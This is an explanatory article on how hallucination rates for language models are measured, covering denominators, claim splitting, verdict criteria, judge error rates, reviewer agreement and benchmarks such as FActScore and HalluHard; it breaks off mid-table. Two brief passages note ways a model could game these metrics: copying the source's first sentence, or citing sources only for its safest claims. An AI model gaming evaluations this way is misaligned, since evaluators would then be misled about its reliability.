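# Measuring hallucination rates from human and external fact-check verdicts

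## How verdicts on AI answers become a hallucination rate

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not it is true. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement a hallucination. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's claims or answers that a reviewer judges to be hallucinations. People use it to compare models or to check whether a new version improves on the old one.

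To measure a hallucination rate, an evaluator chooses prompts, collects the model's answers, splits them into units, obtains a verdict on each unit and combines the verdicts into a percentage. Most of what can change the result happens before the final calculation, and two careful evaluators can report very different rates for the same model.

### From prompts to a percentage

A hallucination rate depends partly on the choice of prompts, because models hallucinate more on hard or misleading questions than on easy ones. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used two public question sets to evaluate language models that exchange answers with one another. The models made a larger share of unsupported claims on TruthfulQA, whose questions were written to mislead, than on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Models also hallucinate significantly more about people and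 things that seldom occur in their training data or have no Wikipedia page, according to the literature review in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026).

In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to control for this. They scored Wikipedia pages by how well connected each page is, as a proxy for how often its content appears in training data. They then sorted the pages into ten levels of difficulty and drew 500 from each, for 5,000 short questions. Their rate is therefore an average over a mix of difficulties they chose, and it can't be expected to hold for someone who asks mostly about obscure subjects.

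A hallucination rate depends on whether its denominator includes abstentions, where a model declines to answer or says it does not know. Bang and colleagues computed their rate over answered questions only, which gave 48.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and 45.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the Llama model had refused 83.1% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4.1%. Over all questions, the order reverses, with wrong answers at about 8% for the Llama model and about 43% for GPT-4o. Both denominators are defensible. The Llama model gave few wrong answers because it gave few answers at all, and it got only 8.7% of the questions right, against 52.6% for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that abstains.

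Next the evaluator decides what to count. A sentence stating that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876 and won two Nobel Prizes contains one mistake, the year, which should be 1867. The sentence is wrong if counted as a single unit, but one-third wrong if split into birthplace, birth year and prizes. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* traces this splitting to FActScore, a 2023 method that broke model-written biographies into single facts and checked each against Wikipedia. Later methods extended it to other long texts and searched the web for evidence.

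As *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, splitting a response into claims helps because correct text hides an isolated error when the whole response gets a single verdict. A language model usually does the splitting, and if it paraphrases a claim, it may silently correct the mistake that the check is meant to find. The paper's tool therefore instructs the model to copy claims word for word.

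Once every claim has a verdict, the evaluator combines the verdicts into a rate. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, defines the rate for each response as the number of claims labelled as hallucinations divided by the total number of claims. To get one figure for many responses, an evaluator can average these rates or pool all the claims. Suppose one response has two claims, one of them labelled as a hallucination, and another has 18 claims, none labelled as hallucinations. The average of the two rates is 25%, and the pooled rate is 5%.

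### The possible verdicts

When a reviewer checks a claim against a document, there are four possible outcomes. A chatbot might, for example, answer visitors' questions from a museum's leaflet, which gives the opening year as 1902 and the collection size as 4,000 paintings.

- The chatbot's claim that the museum opened in 1902 is supported by the source.
- The claim that the museum stands opposite the railway station is true but absent from the source.
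- The claim that the founder had the idea during a walk is unverifiable: the reviewer finds evidence neither for it nor against it.
- The claim that the museum owns 40,000 paintings is false.

Which of these claims count as hallucinations depends on the criterion. Under source support, which many papers call faithfulness, a claim passes only if the given document or reference answer supports it, so the claims about the railway station, the founder's walk and the 40,000 paintings all fail. Under factual correctness, a claim fails only if it is false, whatever the leaflet contains, so only the claim about the 40,000 paintings fails. Under an intermediate criterion, true claims pass whatever their source, but unverifiable claims fail along with false ones.

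Suppose a model gives 100 answers about a set of documents, with 10 claims in each, and reviewers classify all 1,000 claims correctly.

| Verdict (invented data) | Claims | Count all unsupported claims | Count unverifiable and false claims | Count false claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 880 | no | no | no |
| True but absent from the source | 70 | yes | no | no |
| Unverifiable | 30 | yes | yes | no |
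| False | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claim-level hallucination rate | | 12% | 5% | 2% |

The model, the answers and the verdicts are the same in every column, and the highest rate is six times the lowest. (A rate per answer would be different again, since it depends on how the bad claims cluster.)

Real counts show the same effect, though the gap is often smaller. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* evaluated 85,022 claims, of which 77,293 were supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable for lack of outside evidence. The hallucination rate is 6.5% if only claims labeled "hallucinated" count, and 9.1% if the unverifiable ones count too. Labels also differ from paper to paper. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* labels "unsupported" and "unverifiable" claims separately, and counts unsupported claims and those the evidence contradicts, but not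 unverifiable ones. "Unsupported" and "unverifiable" are close in meaning, so a reviewer who draws the line between them slightly differently will change the rate.

Bang and colleagues instead define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input it received. Under this definition, a false answer that repeats an error in the training data is a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. They used Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data because they assumed that most advanced models had trained on it.

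### Who gives the verdict

A first-pass reviewer is a person who labels an answer before any second check. Adjudication is a further review that settles or re-examines earlier verdicts, for instance when two reviewers disagree. An automated judge is a language model or other program that gives verdicts in place of a person. Automated judges cost less than people, and their use has grown fast. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) looked at hallucination papers from the main venues for language technology and counted one that mentioned a language model as judge in 2023 and 40 in 2024.

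Checking an automated verifier's verdicts can substantially change the hallucination count. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compared four versions of a system that answers questions from European heart-disease guidelines. An automated verifier flagged between 141 and 157 claims in each version, but an audit found that only 44.7% to 50.6% of those were true hallucinations. The rest were verifier errors, differences between sources, or version mismatches. Counting every flagged claim as a hallucination would have overstated the number detected by a factor of about two. These percentages apply only to flagged claims. A verifier can also miss hallucinations, so describing both kinds of error takes two numbers.

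### Labelling error and sampling error

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinations that the labelling process flags. Specificity is the share of sound claims that it does not flag.

sensitivity = flagged hallucinations ÷ all hallucinations

specificity = unflagged sound claims ÷ all sound claims

Evaluators estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of claims or answers that have trusted verdicts as well as the judge's own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of an automated judge that passes 30% of incorrect responses and fails 10% of correct ones. As a hallucination check, this judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The paper swaps the two terms because it treats "correct" as the positive result, so readers who compare papers need to check which result each one treats as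 positive.

Now let the same judge loose on the invented 1,000 claims, with only false claims counting as hallucinations. It flags 14 of the 20 false claims, which is respectable. It also flags 98 of the other 980. The evaluator reports a rate of 11.2% when the true rate is 2%, and seven out of every eight flags are wrong. The general relation is:

labelled rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

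*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same relation for posts that break a platform's rules. When the fault is rare, the second term dominates, because the judge has far more sound claims to flag wrongly than bad ones to catch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the raw share estimates how often the judge gives a label, and is an unbiased estimate of the truth only when the judge is perfect. The exception is when the true rate is at the point where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel. For the judge above, that point is 25%, so it reports too many hallucinations when the true rate is lower and too few when it is higher. Evaluators who know the judge's error rates well enough can also solve the relation for the true rate to correct a reported one.

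Errors of this sort are labelling errors. They are separate from sampling error, which arises because an evaluator checks only some of the claims the model might produce. With 1,000 claims, the 11.2% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9.2% to 13.2%. With 100,000 claims, the interval shrinks to about 11.0% to 11.4%, but the true rate is still 2%, so the extra data has only made the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate. These intervals treat the claims as independent. Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the correct interval is usually wider.

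The short-question test by Bang and colleagues has both sampling error and errors in its reference answers. They generate new questions for each run, and over three runs a model's results had a standard deviation of less than 1.01% on average, so sampling error was small. A language model wrote the reference answers. The researchers inspected a subset and found that 2.8% were wrong, a share that adding questions would not reduce.

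The trusted verdicts in a calibration set can also be wrong, since they usually come from people. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if an evaluator treats imperfect human labels as the truth, the judge's estimated sensitivity measures its agreement with the human annotator. A judge that catches an error the human missed is then marked wrong.

### Agreement between reviewers

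Because the truth about each claim is rarely available, evaluators often have two people label the same claims and measure how far they agree. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them. If both reviewers flag very few claims, they will agree on most of the rest by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed share of claims on which the two agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*).

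Suppose two reviewers each flag 120 of the 1,000 claims and give the same label to 90% of them. Chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.79, and kappa is 0.53. Now suppose they each flag only 20 claims and agree on 97%. Kappa falls to 0.23 because chance agreement rises to 0.96, and the reviewers have only five flagged claims in common. The rarer hallucinations are, the less useful percentage agreement is for judging whether reviewers can recognise them.

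Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works for any number of reviewers, with missing verdicts, and with graded scales as well as plain categories. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers agree on six out of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is 0.095, barely above chance. Neither statistic measures accuracy, since two reviewers with the same misconception can agree perfectly.

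### What published evaluations define and leave out

To interpret a published hallucination rate, a reader needs the definition of hallucination, the instructions given to reviewers and the level of agreement between them. Papers often omit these. Schmidtová and colleagues searched 12,418 papers from 2019 to 2024 for mentions of hallucination and human evaluation, read the 150 that ranked highest, and found 64 human evaluations in 61 papers. About half of these evaluations concerned summaries.

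Faithfulness to the source was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers checked outputs against external knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the reviewers had checked against. According to the survey, faithfulness was so common because the input text is the natural comparison in summarisation or translation, and criteria did vary more in question answering. Some 24 papers treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, while 20 divided it into several types or grades. Most were vague about whether a hallucination must contradict the evidence or merely lack support, so it is often impossible to tell how the 30 unverifiable claims in the invented example would have been classified.

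Definitions of hallucination varied across papers. One medical paper counted missing information as a hallucination if the omission could lead to treatment errors after a patient's discharge. Another paper graded errors by whether a newspaper would have to print a correction. A third told reviewers to give a score of zero when there was "no stuff that is not factual". Five papers gave no definition.

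Other omissions were more frequent. Eleven papers did not state how many reviewers they had used, 18 did not provide the guidelines, and 41 described no quality assurance such as training or a pilot round. Six papers included examples in their guidelines. Only eight papers supplied all ten of the details that Schmidtová and colleagues looked for. Forty-seven of the papers appeared at venues that use a checklist to ask for the full instructions to participants, but 14 of those still left the guidelines out.

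One member of the survey team read each paper, and the team did not measure how well its members agreed, although two of them later rechecked all the entries. The survey also gives two counts of the papers that reported no measure of agreement between their reviewers, 27 in the text and 20 in a chart. According to the text, 20 papers reported high agreement, 15 medium and two low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that so few reported low agreement because researchers whose reviewers disagreed tended not to publish the figure.

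## The case for counting every claim the source does not support

Under source support, the museum chatbot's claim about the railway station counts as a hallucination even though it is true. That verdict seems unreasonable to anyone who only wants to know whether the chatbot tells the truth, but its defenders base their case on what a reviewer and a reader can check.

A reviewer with the leaflet in hand can check in a minute whether it supports the station claim. Checking whether the claim is true requires a map. Checking whether the founder really had the idea during a walk might require an archive, and the reviewer might still find no answer. When the standard is source support, the reviewer doesn't need that answer, because a claim the leaflet doesn't support fails whether or not it is true. The verdict also depends less on how much a particular reviewer knows about the town or how long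 they are willing to search.

The visitor has the same difficulty. The claims about the station and the founder's walk are both plausible and the leaflet supports neither, so the visitor can't tell a fact from a guess without doing research. When the leaflet does support a claim, the visitor can check it in the leaflet.

A summary is at fault if it adds a claim that its source does not contain, even if the claim is true. Suppose a family doctor asks a model to summarise a hospital's discharge letter, and the summary includes advice to avoid alcohol while taking the new medicine. The advice may be medically correct, but if it was not in the letter, the doctor will wrongly believe that the hospital has already warned the patient, and may not repeat the warning.

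That argument is much weaker for the museum visitor, who would probably be glad to hear about the station. The view is strongest when the user has asked what a document contains.

### News summaries in 2020

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) checked whether BBC news articles supported one-sentence summaries of them. They defined a summary as containing a hallucination if it has any span of words that the article does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article count as supported.

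"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" splits hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not. In one example, a BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's vote to stand for mayor of London. One system called his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office. Another system renamed the winner "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic. The BBC's own summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which is also extrinsic. The intrinsic type is a little wider than contradicting the source, although people sometimes describe it that way. The article did not deny that Khan had been mayor, but it gave no reason to think he had.

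Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, four from automatic systems and one from the BBC. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in all 2,500 summaries. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. Even under that cautious rule, 73.1% to 79.3% of the automatic summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the system. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63.3% to 71.5% of them and intrinsic ones in 16.9% to 19.9%, and some summaries contained both.

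Annotators then checked whether the hallucinated summaries were true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. This second round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 machine-written summaries, or 93%, apparently because a summary was included if even one annotator had marked it as hallucinated. Depending on the system, only 2.6% to 7.8% of all its summaries were hallucinated but factually correct, or roughly 3% to 11% of the hallucinated ones.

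For these systems, the objection that some unsupported claims are true and harmless hardly mattered. The best of the four started from BERT, an early pretrained language model, and not counting summaries whose additions were true would have lowered its rate from 73.1% to 65.3%. The study does undercount true additions, because annotators judged each summary as a whole and all three had to call it true, so a summary that added a correct date and a wrong name counted as false. These systems also predate today's chatbots, so the results don't show that nine in ten additions by current models are false.

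By the same rule, 76.9% of the BBC's own sentences contained hallucinations, which is harder to defend on the strict view. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these sentences were factual and left them out of the second round. A standard that rejects three-quarters of the sentences written by professional journalists seems to measure something other than error. The usual defence is that journalists wrote the sentences to introduce the articles, not to summarise them, and often included details that the articles did not repeat. Systems trained on these sentences could be expected to add details too, but without a journalist's knowledge of the story.

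Maynez and colleagues used source support to find hallucinations, but they did not hold the strict view themselves. They considered a hallucination acceptable if it made for a better summary and was factual given the document and background knowledge. They also reported that researchers had reached no consensus on this point.

Their data give mixed evidence that source support is easier to judge than truth. The annotators agreed more closely about whether a summary was true than about which parts were hallucinated. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more reviewers, was between 0.88 and 0.91 for truth and between 0.67 and 0.73 for hallucinations. Although the comparison is imperfect because they marked hallucinations word by word in three categories and gave truth a single yes or no, judging support was still not easy with the source in front of them.

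Source support was easier to automate than truth. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether one text follows from another, and gave it only the article and the summary. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with annotators' verdicts on source support and at 0.26 with their verdicts on truth. Maynez and colleagues warned that a system could game such a measure by copying the article's first sentence, since any document supports its own sentences. A system can therefore have a low hallucination rate under source support and still produce useless summaries.

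### Attribution to identified sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard called "attributable to identified sources", under which human annotators judge whether an underlying source supports what a model has stated about the external world. Rashkin and colleagues wrote guidelines that split this judgement into two stages, and tested them on two datasets of conversational question answering, one of summaries and one of text generated from tables. They concluded that the standard could serve as a common framework across such tasks.

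The word "identified" matters because the evaluator must be able to point to the source. A claim does not meet the standard merely because some page somewhere would support it. In summarising, the user has already supplied the source. A chatbot answering an open question may have no document to work from, but an evaluator who wants to apply the same standard can require the model to name its sources.

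### Two checks on a citation

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a test with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model reads each conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so the model under test gives three answers. Outside programming, it has to cite sources in the text of each answer. Fan and colleagues preferred asking for citations to supplying a document because, they argue, a test with a supplied document partly measures whether a model obeys an instruction to stay within that document.

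An automated judge extracts claims from the answers, searches the web and opens the full text of sources, including PDFs. It then checks whether the cited work exists and matches the details given (the reference check) and whether the work supports the claim (the content check). A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, so the claim passes the reference check, but it fails the content check because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the link worked would have missed the mistake.

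Both checks are strict. Under the published instructions for legal questions, the judge must fail a reference if the year or page number is wrong, and fail the content if the source supports only part of the claim. If the reference fails, the content check fails automatically. In a research answer, the judge rejected a real physics article that a human reviewer had accepted, because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645.

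Fan and colleagues reported the two checks separately for research questions, using two models from late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The last column below shows the share of claims that cite a real work that does not support them, calculated as the share that failed either check minus the share that failed the reference check.

| Model and setting | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Real reference, unsupported claim |
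|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. It changed little else for GPT-5.2, and nearly half of that model's claims still cited a real work that did not support them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of such claims halved. Claude's content failures fell by 54 percentage points and its reference failures by 32. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* described the content failures as falling much less than the reference failures, which is true only of the proportional declines, 65% and 82%.

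Part of the difference between the two models may come from the kind of source they cite. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Many of those papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. If this explains the difference, the rate partly reflects which sources a model can read. A model that cites an encyclopedia for a simple point will also do better than one that cites a specialist paper for a difficult point.

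The headline figures mix two units. For law, research and medicine, the judge examined up to five claims from each answer, and the rate is the share of claims that failed. For programming, the rate is the share of whole answers that failed, and one invented package or function fails an answer. The programming rate also measures whether the code refers to things that exist, not whether a source supports the answer. With web search, the average rate over all four subjects was 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Over the three subjects that count claims, it was 30.6% and 45.7%, so the gap between the models almost doubles.

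The judge also extracts only claims with a citation, so the denominator excludes statements with no source, the clearest cases of claims without backing. A model could in principle lower its rate by citing sources only for its safest statements.

The rate is also easy to misread. Outside programming, it counts claims whose cited source failed one of the checks, and some of those claims may well be true. The test therefore did not establish The Decoder's statement that Claude Opus 4.5 with web search produced "incorrect information" in nearly a third of cases.

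To test the judge's reliability, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label the claims in ten research answers. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content checks, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. Most disagreements, both between the students and with the judge, were about strictness. One student wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source, and the other accepted the same idea in different words. Labeling some 120 claims took about ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. Checking claims against only the source therefore saves a reviewer little time when the source is a technical paper.

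### Grading the additions

An evaluator who uses source support as the standard can still record which unsupported additions are harmless. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *FaithBench*, a set of labelled summaries from ten language models, by giving annotators more than two labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes three labels for hallucinations. A hallucination is "unwanted" if it contradicts the article or has no support, "benign" if world knowledge supports it but the article does not contain it, and "questionable" if the annotator can't clearly classify it.

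Under this scheme, the claim about the museum's railway station is a benign hallucination, and the claims about the founder's walk and the 40,000 paintings are unwanted. Of the 1,000 hypothetical claims in the earlier table, 70 would be benign hallucinations and 50 unwanted. An evaluator could report that 12% of claims go beyond the source and 5% are unwanted. The doctor with the discharge letter needs the first figure, and the museum might care only about the second. This is a good answer to the complaint that measuring source support penalises harmless truths, because the true additions stay in the count and readers can see how many there are.

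However, a reviewer can't call an addition benign without knowing, or finding out, that it is true. That brings back some of the research that measuring source support was meant to avoid. In the invented example, only the 120 unsupported claims would need a second check.

Bao and colleagues also found low agreement between annotators on the benign and questionable labels, so a rate that depends on those labels is less reliable than a plain count of unsupported claims. Automatic hallucination detectors did poorly too, with accuracy near 50%. However, FaithBench is deliberately difficult. Bao and colleagues took its 75 articles from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, choosing articles on which detectors had often disagreed about the summaries. Both people and detectors would probably do better on ordinary summaries.

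Vectara's leaderboard originally used the company's own detection model. Vectara has since introduced FaithJudge, an automated judge that works from a pool of hallucination examples labelled by people. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, it has also extended the leaderboard from summaries to answering questions from documents and describing data in words. With Qwen-2.5, a small open model, as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 71.9% on FaithBench, where guessing would score 50%.

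## The case for counting only false claims

Other evaluators prefer factual correctness, because they want a hallucination rate to measure how often a model says something untrue. The museum chatbot's claim about the railway station is true and helps visitors catch a train, but its claim about the 40,000 paintings misleads them, because the museum owns only a tenth as many.

The main argument for counting only false claims is that they cause the harm. A wrong dose can hurt a patient even if it comes with a citation. Since a correct dose is safe even if the supplied leaflet omits it, a rate that treats the two alike is a poor measure of the risk of acting on an answer.

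Reference documents also leave things out. In the 2020 study of news summaries, three-quarters of the BBC's own summary sentences failed the source-support test. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), three language models wrote roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects that came up. A document can also be wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot's claim that the film *Kick* had won Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for new directors. One passage in Wikipedia supported the claim, but a table of awards there correctly listed only one.

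Many questions have no single correct source. If someone asks a chatbot who Charles Babbage was, an evaluator could check the answer against many different books. If the evaluator picks one, the hallucination rate depends on that choice. If the model has to cite its own sources, a true claim can count as a hallucination because the model gave the wrong page number.

Bang and colleagues object that judging truth requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. This is a serious problem for claims about the causes of a war, but less so for birthplaces and dates, where the methods that count only false claims began.

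### FActScore

Min and colleagues tested FActScore on biographies because these consist mostly of specific, checkable statements. Once a reviewer has looked for each single claim, or "atomic fact", in English Wikipedia, the result is the answer's factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

If 18 of a biography's 30 claims are supported, its precision is 60%. An evaluator who treats the other 12 as hallucinations would report a hallucination rate of 40%. The model's score is its average precision over the biographies it writes, excluding any it declines to write. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong nationality lowers the score no more than a wrong film credit.

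For the human evaluation, freelancers checked model-written biographies of people drawn from a sample of 183 who had Wikipedia pages. In 2023, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5% for precision and its ChatGPT 58.3%, while PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Part of that drop may occur because a true detail is more likely to be missing from an obscure person's short Wikipedia page.

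Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, in which a language model judges each claim, usually with the help of retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two points of the human score, but the best variant wasn't always the same one. Comparing overall scores lets wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. A judge that labelled claims at random would have given InstructGPT 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score.

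Reviewers give the label "Not-supported" both to claims that Wikipedia contradicts and to claims for which they find no evidence there. Min and colleagues stated that they were testing whether a source that readers trust supports a claim, not whether the claim was "globally true or false".

### SAFE and VeriScore

One way to address gaps in a source is to use a larger one. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense on its own, and drops claims that it classifies as not worth checking. SAFE then runs five Google searches per claim, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), and the language model labels the claim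 by whether the results support it. A claim for which the search finds no evidence counts as not supported.

SAFE uses only the short snippets on the search results page. It rejected the claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays throughout his career, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support this. Repetitive snippets also led it to conclude wrongly that *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

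Searching the web may therefore add less than one would expect. *FactAlign* (2024) reran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. *FactAlign* concludes that the change made very little difference. But two counts can correlate closely even if one is consistently higher, and the correlation was weaker for unsupported claims, which determine the hallucination rate.

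Song and colleagues were more concerned about which claims the earlier methods checked. FActScore and SAFE split everything in an answer into claims, and SAFE's lists of claims included "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". If an answer compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, no search result will support the comparison, so the figure of speech lowers the model's score.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with any details of time and place needed to identify it. It ignores advice, fiction and opinion. It searches Google for each claim, and a language model judges the claim from the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. However, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some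 of the unsuitable claims.

VeriScore defines supported, contradicted and inconclusive verdicts, but Song and colleagues merged the last two into "unsupported" because the search results had contradicted very few claims in a human check. A claim with no evidence therefore counts against the model here too, as long as the extractor classified it as verifiable.

The published VeriScore figures combine precision with a measure of length. An answer gets full marks for length if it has at least K supported claims, where K is the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of prompt. If K is 20, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but gets half marks for length. Its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67%. In 2024 GPT-4o had the best average over six kinds of text, 66.5%, but this doesn't mean that it hallucinated a third of its claims.

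*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the judge, and defines the factuality of an answer as the share of its claims that the judge finds supported.

### When the search finds nothing

That definition counts unsupported claims as false. Checkers can only see whether the evidence they found supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all fail a claim when the evidence does neither, so they are tests of source support with a larger source. The true claim about the railway station would probably pass, since a map or a web page would confirm it, but the claim about the founder's walk would fail.

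Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the evidence came from the page as a whole, often from what it left out. For example, the chatbot listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films, but her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. That is good evidence against the claim, because a film's page usually names its notable cast. The chatbot also said that Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. His page didn't mention this either, but that omission is weaker evidence. Reviewers had marked three more claims as unsupported by mistake, typically because the information was not on the subject's own page. The rest were mostly subjective statements.

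A rate that counts only claims contradicted by evidence will usually miss invented details about obscure subjects. If a model invents a charity donation by a minor actor, for example, nobody is likely to have published a denial. This is a strong objection to such a rate, since these inventions are what many people mean by hallucination.

Saeed and Razniewski counted unverifiable claims as a separate category. For each article, an automated judge extracted up to ten claims and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the judge rated 68.4% of claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as having insufficient evidence. The table applies three ways of treating unverifiable claims to these figures and to the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical claims, of which 950 are true, 30 unverifiable and 20 false.

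| Treatment of unverifiable claims | Rate for invented claims | Rate for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as hallucinations | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| Leave them out of the calculation | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Keep them in the total as non-hallucinations | 2.0% | 1.2% |

If the verdicts are right, the share of false claims must lie between the values in the top and bottom rows. A range of 2% to 5% is narrow enough to be useful, but a range of 1% to 32% leaves open whether GPT-5-mini is very reliable or wrong about nearly a third of what it writes. The lower limit is also sensitive to small errors. If the Wikipedia article contradicted one in 33 of the claims marked "insufficient", the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

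An automated checker can return "not enough information" for claims that are false. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) evaluates a checker on 293 claims with known labels, some based on Wikipedia and others taken from the real world. The checker gave this verdict to 30 of the real-world claims, but only six of them had that label, and 19 were false. A rate that counted only refuted claims would have missed those 19. Across the whole set, the checker gave the same verdict to 34 claims that were known to be true or false, and for 33 of them it already had all the evidence it needed. Rules meant to stop it from making assertions it could not support were part of the cause.

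Missing evidence can also count in a claim's favour. Under the guidelines in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators mark a claim that something has not happened as supported if they find no report that it has. The guidelines use the example of a claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024.

Papers also define the middle category differently. *OpenFC* (2026) has a separate label, "conflicting evidence", for claims on which credible sources disagree. *ElementCheck* (2026) puts those claims under "not enough evidence", so even the unverifiable share is hard to compare between papers.

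### How splitting changes the score

Every method described here divides by the number of claims, which depends on how the evaluator splits the answer. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." The sentence contains two mistakes, because Babbage was English and was not a food critic.

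- A coarse split produces two claims, that he was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic. Both contain a mistake, and the hallucination rate is 100%.
- A fine split produces four claims, that he was a mathematician, a philosopher, a food critic and French. Two are false, and the rate is 50%.

A splitter that extracted only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" would lower the rate to 0%. Coarse splitting doesn't always raise the rate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that judges tended to pass compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

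To measure the effect, Wanner and colleagues applied seven splitting set-ups to the same biographies (500 from each of 12 language models) and scored the results with FActScore's automated judge. Four of the set-ups show the range.

| Splitting set-up | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | Score for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt (coarse) | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
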